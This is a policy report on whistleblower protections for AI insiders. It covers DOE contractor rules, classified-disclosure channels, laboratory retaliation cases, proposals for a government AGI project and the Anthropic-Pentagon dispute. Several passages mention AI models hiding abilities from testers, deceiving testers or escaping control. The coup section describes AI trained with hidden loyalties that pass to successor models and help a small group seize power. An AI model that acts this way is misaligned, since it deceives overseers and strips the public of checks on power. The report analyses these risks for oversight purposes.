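Under eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*, a contractor employee normally has 90 days to complain of retaliation, and the department gives her employer a copy of the complaint. An investigator reports within about two months, and an administrative judge then holds a hearing. She must show that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation. Her employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The judge can order the contractor to reinstate her, pay her lost wages and cover her legal costs.

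Part 708 also protects workers who refuse to take part in dangerous work or to break a federal health or safety law. They must first ask their employer to fix the problem, and must report it to an official or the employer within 30 days of refusing. A similar rule for AI staff would need a wider definition of danger, since an order to build an unlawful surveillance system may not threaten anyone's physical safety.

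Enforcement is the program's main weakness. A contractor that ignores an order may lose some reimbursement or its contract, but the department does not have to act. In 1998 a federal court dismissed a worker's suit to make the department enforce a $300,000 award. The judge called Part 708 "a mere milquetoast of a regulation, essentially unenforceable in court." The department revised the rule the next year without giving workers a way to enforce their awards.

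Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 offers another route for nuclear safety complaints. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can usually sue in federal court if it has not issued a final decision within a year. Walter Tamosaitis, a manager at a nuclear waste plant under construction at the Hanford site in Washington state, raised technical concerns about the plant's design and took this route after losing his position in 2010. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit ruled that he could have a jury trial, and his employer settled that August for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

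Section 211 protects reports about breaches of the nuclear energy laws. It would not normally protect a scientist who reported that an AI model had hidden its abilities from testers, unless the model affected the safety of nuclear material or a nuclear facility.

### The channel for classified complaints

Part 708 does not authorize anyone to disclose classified information, and a worker who improperly does so in her report loses the right to file a complaint under Part 708. Congress addressed this problem in October 1999, in the defense authorization act for 2000. The same act created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, after allegations that China had stolen warhead designs.

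Section 3164 of that act protects Energy Department employees and contractor staff who disclose classified evidence through an approved route. They may report a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress. The Department of Energy's *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001) set out the steps:

1. The worker asks the department's inspector general whether the intended recipient may have the information.
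2. She gives the inspector general any marked documents, and any unmarked ones from a classified subject area, for a classification review.
3. She follows the inspector general's instructions on storing and sending the material.
4. She makes her disclosure to a member of the congressional committee that oversees the agency concerned, a cleared member of its staff, the inspector general, the FBI or another office that the energy secretary has approved.

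Unlike the urgent-concern procedure for intelligence staff, this channel does not require anyone to find a complaint urgent or credible before it reaches Congress. A laboratory employee can also go to the committee responsible for the program, while an engineer on a classified Army contract has no comparable right.

The law is still in force. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the Energy Department's defense provisions into Title 10 of the U.S. Code, where section 6242 now covers the program. The program's security rules were also in force in December 2025, according to *What are the purpose and scope of this part?*, CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulation.

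There is less reason to think workers rely on this program. When GAO listed the primary ways for contractor staff to seek a remedy in 2016, it named Part 708, the Labor Department's process and the general contractor law, but not this program. The program also depends on the department's inspector general, one of several President Trump removed in January 2025. Under the text of PolicyRisk's *Whistleblower Protection Program*, the inspector general must help a worker make a disclosure but has no deadline for doing so.

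| | Part 708 | Section 211 | Classified-disclosure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Covered, if substantial and specific | Generally not covered | Not listed |
| Deadline for a retaliation complaint | 90 days | 180 days | None in the statute |
| Who decides | Energy Department | Labor Department or a federal court | Energy Department |
| Can the worker enforce an order herself? | No | Yes | The statute gives that power to the energy secretary |
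| Classified reports | No authority to make them | No authority to make them | Protected through the approved route |

If an AI tester found that a classified model was dangerous but nobody had broken a law or grossly mismanaged the work, she would fall into the gap shown in the first and last rows. Part 708 would cover the danger but not authorize a classified report, while the classified program, which would authorize the report, does not cover that kind of danger. She could still report it to a cleared inspector general, but she could not rely on the classified program to protect her job.

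It is also unclear whether AI work would count. The 2001 rule defines "defense activities" as work on nuclear weapons, on nuclear material for military use or on safeguarding either. Its introduction is broader and includes all the department's activities that involve classified information. The introduction would cover a scientist who built a classified cyberattack model at Los Alamos, but the definition, which is the part with legal force, might not.

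### Staff who lost their jobs

In 2002 Los Alamos hired two former police officers, Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, to investigate theft and fraud. They reported missing equipment and improper purchases, and complained that managers were obstructing them. The laboratory fired both that November. The Energy Department's inspector general called the decision "incomprehensible", and the University of California rehired them within two months. The laboratory's director resigned in January 2003, and Walp later received a $930,000 settlement. In April the department announced that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition for the first time.

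The department's power over the contract mattered in that case, but so did publicity. Walp and Doran could talk to reporters and congressional investigators about stolen equipment because most of the facts were unclassified. If they had been investigating the theft of a secret AI model, they could have told the press very little.

Shawn Carpenter, a network security analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, traced hackers who had broken into Sandia's systems and found that they had also taken files from military networks. His supervisors told him to concentrate on protecting Sandia, but he passed his findings to Army investigators and then the FBI. Sandia fired him in January 2005. In February 2007, a New Mexico jury found that the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that ran Sandia under contract had wrongly dismissed him, and it awarded him more than $4 million, mostly in punitive damages.

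Carpenter won under state law, which may no longer protect workers like him. Much of Sandia is on Kirtland Air Force Base. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against another contractor's employee at the base, holding that workers there cannot bring employment claims that New Mexico recognized only after it gave the land to the federal government. If the government moved an AI project from San Francisco to a federal site, its staff could lose California's whistleblower protections, even if they kept the same employer.

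James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in early 2013 arguing for the elimination of nuclear weapons. He had written it in his own time, and the laboratory's reviewers had cleared it as unclassified. Days after publication, officials decided that it contained classified information. The laboratory disciplined Doyle, and officials searched his home computer. The laboratory dismissed him in July 2014 and called it a layoff. The article remained available on the journal's website.

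Doyle's experience shows that following the review procedure does not always protect an author. Reviewers at Los Alamos had decades of guidance on nuclear secrets and still disagreed about an article on public policy. If officials began classifying AI research, they would have much less experience, so staff could expect more such reversals. A worker in Doyle's position also risks losing the protection of Part 708, because her employer could argue that her article improperly disclosed classified information.

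### How far a prosecution can go

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, copied a large quantity of nuclear weapons code and data to an unsecured network and then to portable tapes, some of which investigators never found. He was not a whistleblower. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, while officials suspected him of spying for China. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. They never charged him with giving anything to a foreign country.

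A judge denied Lee bail, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened after an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's conduct. In September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defense information and went free with a sentence of time served. Judge James Parker apologized to him for how the government had held him.

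When Lee copied the files, they were marked "Protect as Restricted Data", a label for computer material that might contain secrets but that nobody had formally reviewed. Officials classified them as Secret and Confidential only afterward. An AI laboratory would have a lot of similar material, including training logs and partly trained models. A researcher who kept copies for convenience could face serious charges if officials later classified them.

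Lee's case also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Some Asian American scientists' groups called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories, arguing that investigators had singled him out because of his ethnicity. Fear of being singled out in this way could be more damaging at frontier AI companies, where many researchers were born in China. It would also discourage them from reporting problems, because a report can lead security staff to examine the person who made it.

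### What the auditors found

GAO examined 87 Part 708 complaints filed between 2009 and 2014 at ten of the department's largest sites. The sample does not represent every site, but it shows how the program treated people without legal training. In one case, the Office of Hearings and Appeals dismissed a worker's complaint that a contractor had allowed changes to classified weapons drawings without proper approval. The department's inspector general later found that the worker was right. An AI insider who reported unauthorized changes to a classified model could also have her complaint dismissed if she described the problem badly.

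The Department of Energy had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years, plus one warning letter. In 2013 it decided that it lacked the authority to enforce its own policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had already enforced the policy twice. All the department's employee-concerns managers whom GAO asked about the issue knew of contractors that had made staff afraid to speak up, though the small number of penalties could still mean that few violations were proven.

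At one site, a contractor used a public-records request to learn about an employee's dealings with the department's concerns program. It then warned its staff at a meeting not to use the program, and their complaints fell sharply. The official who ran the program there told GAO, "if I had a concern, I would not use it." At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a contractor fired its concerns manager, Sandra Black. She said the company was punishing her for cooperating with the auditors. POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE Has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* also recounts her claim.

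In January 2017 the department clarified that it can fine contractors for retaliation related to nuclear safety, and in 2019 it revised its rules for concerns programs. GAO lists four of its six recommendations as implemented. It closed a fifth, which called for evaluating the general contractor law, because the department never found out which contractors had failed to adopt that law. Congress made the law permanent anyway in December 2016.

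The sixth recommendation, for an independent way to measure whether staff feel able to raise concerns, remains open after ten years. The department's assessors carried out 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal year 2025 and found significant weaknesses in how sites surveyed their staff. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department revised its operating directives for the laboratories in August 2026 to streamline oversight. Less supervision could speed up research, but it would leave the department more dependent on contractors' own accounts of how they treat their staff.

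### Frontier AI at the laboratories

AI companies already work closely with the laboratories. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models and running AI agents. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) credits the mission with billions of dollars in public-private partnerships.

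Some of the laboratories' AI work involves national security. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Sandia is developing AI tools for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. Congress also gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models for science.

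CSIS worries mainly about hackers, since data that passes through many partners is only as safe as the weakest of them. The partnerships also bring people with different legal protections into the same project. Suppose a Los Alamos physicist and an AI company's engineer discover that a model gives false results in weapons simulations, and that managers have hidden this from Congress. The physicist can use both Part 708 and the classified-disclosure program.

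The engineer's protection depends on what kind of agreement her company has with the government. Part 708 covers companies that sell goods or services under a contract or subcontract directly related to work at a department site. A research partnership in which the company sells nothing might not qualify. The classified-disclosure rules define a contractor more broadly, including parties to other kinds of government agreement. She might therefore have a protected way to tell Congress what the managers had hidden, but no claim under Part 708 if she first told the physicist's boss.

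### What would carry over to an AI workforce

The strongest argument for bringing AI staff under laboratory rules is that some information is dangerous to release. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at wartime Los Alamos, each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Hall was 19 and believed it would be dangerous for only one country to have the weapon. An AI researcher could give away model weights for a similar reason, and a rule that excused her because of her good intentions would also have excused Hall.

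The laboratories also show that the government can keep secrets and still give contractor staff a direct route to Congress. That route would be worth copying for any classified AI project. It would work better, still without letting anyone publish secrets, if it covered serious dangers even when no law has been broken, set a deadline for the inspector general's help, and let workers go to court themselves.

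Citizenship is a harder problem. The laboratories employ many foreign scientists, but mostly on unclassified research. They can separate that work from weapons design by building, network and subject. At a frontier AI company, many foreign staff work on the same model as everyone else. Part 708 has no citizenship requirement, so it would protect a foreign researcher who reported an unclassified danger, though it could not extend her visa.

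Commercial products make the separation even harder. A company could train a secret military model from one that millions of people use, whereas a weapons laboratory has no public version of a warhead. An employee who described a flaw in the public model might reveal a weakness in the secret one. The company would also depend less on the Energy Department's money than Triad does, so a threat to withhold its fee would be less effective. But customers and outside researchers can find faults in a commercial model without an insider's help, which nobody outside the government can do with a warhead.

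Back pay under Part 708 can make up much of a laboratory physicist's loss, but not the unvested shares that an AI researcher may lose with her job. The rule also lets a judge order other remedies needed to give relief, which might include those shares.

Unlike most laboratory scientists, AI researchers can easily find another employer. Someone who distrusts her company's safety decisions can join a rival, and the prospect of losing her gives managers a reason to listen. A weapons designer can realistically work at only a few places, all of which depend on the same department for clearances and money. If the government put frontier AI under one classified project, AI researchers would be in the same position.

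## How do proposals for a government-led AGI project treat secrecy and dissent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Most proposals for a government-led project to build it cover secrecy at length but include little about what staff could do if they thought the project was going wrong. One test of each plan is whether an insider could take a concern to someone the project's leaders cannot overrule. Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design, the most detailed, would allow this for technical dangers, but probably not for officials' misuse of the AI.

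### Who would run the project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea of a government-led AGI project prominent in November 2024. MeriTalk reported that its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. According to *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online forum discussion, the commission wanted the executive branch to have funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission did not propose rules on who would make decisions, what would be secret or how staff could object.

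Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a project five months earlier in *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the labs, the cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture more or less voluntarily, with a relationship like Boeing's with the Defense Department. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this would happen by 2027 or 2028 regardless of whether people wanted it, but he also preferred it to private development because he did not want a company's chief executive to command such a powerful weapon. By December 2026, the government had put pressure on the labs but had not merged them.

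*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such fast-moving work day to day. The labs would therefore build the AI, while officials supervised at a high level and monitored security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

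*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends against a single project unless necessary to reduce other risks. If the government creates one anyway, the paper favors a partnership with companies over nationalization and recommends letting several organizations sell access to the resulting AI.

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a project jointly owned by several democracies. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he gives the United States 52 percent of the votes. Eight other founding members would share 15 percent. Four are the countries with which the US shares intelligence most closely, and the other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would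 need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

Companies would do the technical work under most of these plans, so most researchers would probably remain company employees and depend on the whistleblower laws for contractors. Those laws exclude work for intelligence agencies, and Harris and Harris want the NSA and the CIA to support the Energy Department.

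### The case for secrecy

The most common reason given for a secret project is to prevent theft. Aschenbrenner thinks China could easily steal model weights and the main training discoveries from private labs. He would accept extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". Harris and Harris report that lab insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing weights. Outsiders cannot check this because the sources are anonymous, though Linwei Ding has been convicted of stealing AI secrets.

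Secrecy could also give a project time to be careful. MacAskill wants it to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down when its AI starts improving rapidly. A project whose rival holds the same weights can't easily do that, because the rival may overtake it while it fixes a safety problem. This argument should carry some weight even with an insider who thinks the project is moving too fast, since publishing the project's methods could make a pause harder to achieve.

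Davidson and colleagues would make most information public, except where it would help someone misuse the AI. They would give new hacking capabilities first to the people who defend critical systems. A tester's record of how she got a model to help design a pathogen is dangerous in itself, so it should stay secret even if it proves that her managers ignored a warning.

These are reasons to protect methods, weights and detailed test results, but they do much less to justify hiding that a project exists. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that China would notice a superintelligence data center from its energy use. If officials hid the project anyway, they would mainly be hiding it from American voters.

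*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that each program deploying frontier AI keep a register of its decisions. Officials could classify the contents of an entry but not its existence. A congressional committee could then request a decision whose details were classified, and an insider could point investigators to the entry without describing its contents. The register would not help with decisions that officials never recorded.

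Some advocates of public control are not mainly worried about foreign rivals. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued that oligarchs should not control a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. That is a reason for government ownership, but not for keeping the work secret.

### What overseers would miss

Technical staff are likely to notice a dangerous model first. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people in labs and government that company policy teams filter what officials learn. Some researchers wanted to share concerns with the government, but their employers did not allow it. Harris and Harris propose that the project's overseers talk to researchers "directly and constantly", and that researchers have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.

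Direct conversations would help, but they could easily be blocked in a classified project, because someone close to the project's leadership might decide whether an overseer had a need to know. Harris and Harris do not settle who would appoint the overseers or who could dismiss them. They also suggest that fast private background checks might replace formal security clearances for data center staff. Under the current rules, staff without clearances could not see classified information, so the project would need to keep their work unclassified or get the rules changed.

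The Manhattan Project shows how little an objection can achieve when it reaches only the people already in charge. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the bomb, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of the project only after President Franklin Roosevelt died. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that many other scientists disputed the four physicists' view on using the bomb against Japan, in the Franck Report and in a petition by Leo Szilard, but neither document stopped the bombing.

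Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that degree of secrecy. He would involve Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He trusts established institutions to check the project's leaders, citing, for example, generals who refuse illegal orders. But in a footnote on private labs, he says that a chief executive could seize power without help from employees, because AI would by then do most of their work. A government project would carry the same risk, since fewer people could refuse an order or report it if AI replaced most of the staff. Davidson and colleagues therefore want employees to keep some influence over development even after AI could do their jobs.

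A government-led project might also weaken Congress's control over funding. Harris and Harris recommend funding that does not expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes cannot freeze the work. They acknowledge that Congress would give up some of its power. A committee that learned of an abuse from an insider could still investigate, but it would lose some of the leverage that annual budgets provide.

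### A channel that must settle the dispute

Several agencies let staff formally disagree with a decision through a dissent channel. Some channels only make sure that leaders hear the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to have one that must resolve it, because she expects the most important disputes to concern technical safety. Her model is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power. In an AGI project, it would work roughly like this:

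1. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe submits an objection. Contractors can use the channel as well as federal employees.
2. A surrogate can present the case for her, so that she stays anonymous.
3. Three people with relevant expertise review it. They should ideally come from outside her chain of command, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the project's internal audit team.
4. The panel reaches a decision, which the researcher can appeal.

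The surrogate matters because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels, and some agencies have retaliated despite rules forbidding it. But anonymity would be hard to preserve in a secret project. If only five people have seen a test, a manager who reads the objection will have few suspects. The surrogate and the panel would also need access to the secret before anyone complained. Otherwise, the researcher might have to ask her managers for permission to explain the problem.

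A panel can judge a design more easily against an agreed standard. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. There is no comparable standard for a model that may be hiding its abilities, and experts disagree widely about the risks, so a panel could easily conclude that the evidence was uncertain and leave the managers' decision in place. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say who would hear an appeal in an AGI project. If it were the project's director, the objection could go back to the person who had caused it.

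It is also unclear whether the law would protect the objector. The Office of Special Counsel calls the question of whether existing protections cover dissent channels "untested". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress name the channels in both the Whistleblower Protection Act and the law for civilian contractors, and adopt her broader test for reporting AI dangers. Congress would also have to drop the contractor law's exception for intelligence work. Otherwise, an engineer on an NSA project who used the channel would have no protection under the amended law.

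### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let junior technical staff who saw signs of an extreme and imminent danger order an immediate halt to a training run, before anyone had decided whether they were right. Senior staff would take turns as the one person designated to carry out the order. Whoever held that role would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them.

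Within the hour, the researcher might have to justify the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to a board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether training could resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares letting staff pause a training run with the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line, and with airline training that teaches junior crew to speak up. The analogy is imperfect because a spy could stop a run for a foreign government, or a colleague could do it to win an internal argument. She accepts some risk of sabotage and limits it by requiring senior approval after about an hour. She also offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. The stronger version makes more sense if a model could escape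 control before anyone had time to answer a request.

For urgent warnings, she suggests adapting CRITIC, a government system that has carried intelligence alerts to the president and other senior officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one. According to a 1979 description, the NSA ran the system, and only the NSA could send a message to its final destination. She thinks the agency could run the new system too, but that would work poorly for warnings about the NSA's own conduct unless another office could also send messages.

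A pause gives an insider more power than a complaint does because managers must get approval to continue. But a pause stops only model development. If an agency were using a finished model to watch political opponents, pausing the next training run would not stop the surveillance.

### Who could overrule the leaders

The table compares the proposals on who would hear an objection and whether that person would be independent.

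| Proposal | Who would control it | How staff could object | Who outside would know | Could a concern reach someone the leaders cannot overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission | The executive branch, through contracts | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Aschenbrenner | A joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government | Not addressed | Congress | Congress could hear it, but staff have no stated route |
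| Harris and Harris | Labs, under government supervision | Direct talks with overseers and a duty to report | Elected officials, in some form | Unclear, because the overseers' independence is unsettled |
| Davidson and colleagues | Government and companies, with shared authority | Secure reporting channels | Legislators from all major parties, courts, auditors and ideally allies | Yes, if staff can lawfully reach them |
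| MacAskill | Member governments, with a US majority | Not addressed | Partner governments | Partners could act, but staff have no stated route |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The US government, with a binding board | A dissent panel and emergency pauses | Congress, through audits and reports | Yes for technical safety, but not clearly for misuse |

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a board created by Congress would have the power to overrule managers and stop the project. Technical experts would sit on it as full members. Before the project trained a large model, used one internally or gave it more access, technical teams would have to show that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. She takes the board's membership rules largely from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an advisory body. The president appoints that body's five members, the Senate confirms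 them, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

A president could still weaken the board by replacing its members. Congress could forbid removing them without cause, but the D.C. Circuit's 2025 ruling on the Merit Systems Protection Board makes it doubtful that courts would enforce such a rule. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership, so its members might come to share the managers' view of what risks are acceptable.

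Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board to technical safety so that a few experts do not decide how the country uses AGI. The limit is sensible, but it leaves out many of the abuses an insider might want to report. A researcher could get a binding decision from the board about a model that was deceiving its testers, but would probably have to go elsewhere to report officials who were using the model to spy on protesters. She also proposes a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction. That office could investigate the spying but could not order officials to stop.

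Davidson and colleagues deal better with misuse. They want legislative committees and courts to oversee a centralized project, and legislators from every major party to receive information about it. Independent auditors would have enough access to check whether officials had redacted too much. The legislature might have to approve the removal of top project officials, though in the United States this could face the same constitutional objection as a protected board. The proposal is weakest on how staff would reach these overseers. Davidson and colleagues recommend secure channels and protection from retaliation as a failsafe, but they do not set out the procedure or the legal changes needed.

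MacAskill's proposal gives outsiders the most physical power. Each founding government would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of those governments would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole model. Half the data centers would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut data centers down, so an American president could not simply overrule a partner that used one.

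However, he includes no way for staff to alert those partners. An American engineer who told Dutch officials that the United States was secretly misusing the project could face prosecution for giving defense information to a foreign government. To protect such disclosures, the treaty would have to name officials in each partner country as authorized recipients, and Congress would have to change US law to match. Otherwise, partner governments would have the power to stop an abuse but might never hear about it from the people who saw it.

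### The case against a national project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they expect other countries to attack it. They write that such a project assumes rivals "will agree to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in The Week, 2025). AI Safety Newsletter's article of the same name explains that a country that controlled superintelligence could threaten its rivals, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage might deter every country from trying.

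Harris and Harris argue that sabotage is just as likely if private labs build the technology as if the government does. They are probably right that a rival would care more about what an AI could do than about who owned it. But an openly declared race led by the government could make the threat harder for a rival to ignore. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that no country could count on a substantial lead. If he is right, secrecy would give a project less time for safety than its supporters hope.

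This alternative could also expose insiders to prosecution. Fortune (2025) describes it as a mixture of deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Deterrence depends on countries knowing roughly how advanced their rivals are, so an employee who revealed her lab's progress might provoke an attack on it. Officials would have a strong reason to prosecute her, even if she only wanted to show that the lab was being reckless.

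Nuclear comparisons may also mislead people about how much secrecy AI needs, since AI has many more civilian uses than nuclear weapons do. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that these comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more companies with shareholders around the world. The government could block unsafe products and vet staff, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies. He thinks this would concentrate power less than a government project would, because the company and the government could each resist the other. He also expects a company to be more open than a project run by security agencies, and notes that a US government project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence.

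Under this plan, an insider could still use the existing channels for reporting unclassified wrongdoing. If the company sold shares to the public, federal law would also protect her when she reported suspected securities fraud. Bostrom lists whistleblower rules among the burdens that may discourage AI companies from going public, which suggests that the companies expect the rules to matter.

Bostrom's plan would also make it harder for one company to do both open and secret work, because foreign governments could buy large stakes and US security rules limit foreign influence over cleared companies. Officials could require the company to restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information, as they do with defense contractors, but that would undermine the shared control he wants. He also accepts that a fast-moving AGI company might need government representatives inside it or a formal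 partnership with the government. An employee whose work became classified through such a partnership would again have to find a cleared official independent of the people she wanted to report.

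## How could an insider expose a state's misuse of powerful AI?

An insider who finds officials using AI against their own citizens can lawfully take the evidence to a cleared inspector general, and sometimes to Congress. But evidence is hard to find at AI companies, which see little of what agencies do with their models. AI may also replace many of the people who would otherwise notice an abuse or refuse to take part in it.

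### How AI could help a small group seize power

Even dictators depend on soldiers who obey orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check and let a few people, or even one, take control of an established democracy.

Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. The paper describes a scenario in which a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority. Even without robots, loyal AI systems in government offices could help a leader spy on opponents, censor critics and spread propaganda until elections no longer threatened him.

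Someone could also build AI with a hidden loyalty. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could secretly order them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, and the loyalty might eventually reach military systems that had passed every security test. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

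A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into a military's autonomous systems. They might need to control only part of the armed forces, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

All of these plans depend on secrecy. A hidden loyalty is of little use once people know about it, and a legislature that learned of robots loyal to one man could refuse to pay for them. The best time to expose such a plan is early, while people still write the training instructions and review the code. Davidson and colleagues note that a group using AI to develop weapons would not need human workers "who might whistleblow". As AI replaced these workers, the danger would grow and fewer people would be in a position to expose it.

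The argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as hacking and strategy, which the paper described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time. The paper also predicts strong pressure for government AI to obey the law. Tracking political opponents, however, takes much less capable AI. A government with access to people's messages, posts and travel records could use existing models to sort those records on a scale that once required thousands of analysts.

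### What company staff can see

Breaking Defense reported that by May 2026 the Defense Department had approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle Secret or more sensitive data. It was unclear how the department would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what a supplier can see. Anthropic supplied the department with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude models for national security work. The company cannot read the department's prompts or see the risk scores that monitoring software gives them. Once the department or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of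 Americans was a contract term that it had no technical means to enforce.

An Anthropic engineer would probably learn of a breach only by accident, perhaps from a customer's bug report or a contractor's remark. This supports a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) who doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use.

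OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and its cleared staff stay involved. If this works as described, a few OpenAI employees might notice misuse, although the department could easily work out which of them had reported it. CDO Magazine reported that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract, which might not include the same safeguards. Many government contracts also forbid companies to keep usage data, as Forethought's paper on government deployment pointed out. An engineer who noticed something suspicious might later find the records gone.

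Company staff may see more if the Pentagon goes ahead with a plan to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in approved data centers and only cleared company staff could have access. Training data can reveal what a model is for. For example, an engineer who trained a model on files about protest organizers could suspect its purpose without seeing any prompts.

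The officials who type the prompts and read the answers will nearly always know more about how the AI is used than anyone at the company, so the person best placed to expose an abuse is often a government analyst.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In late 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on government use of its models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

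Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the department. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

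Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The day after the department's formal determination, the official who wrote its risk memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin blocked the government's measures, and the government's appeal was still open in the Ninth Circuit in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

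The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 under a broader 2018 law. By two votes to one, it upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive. He found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

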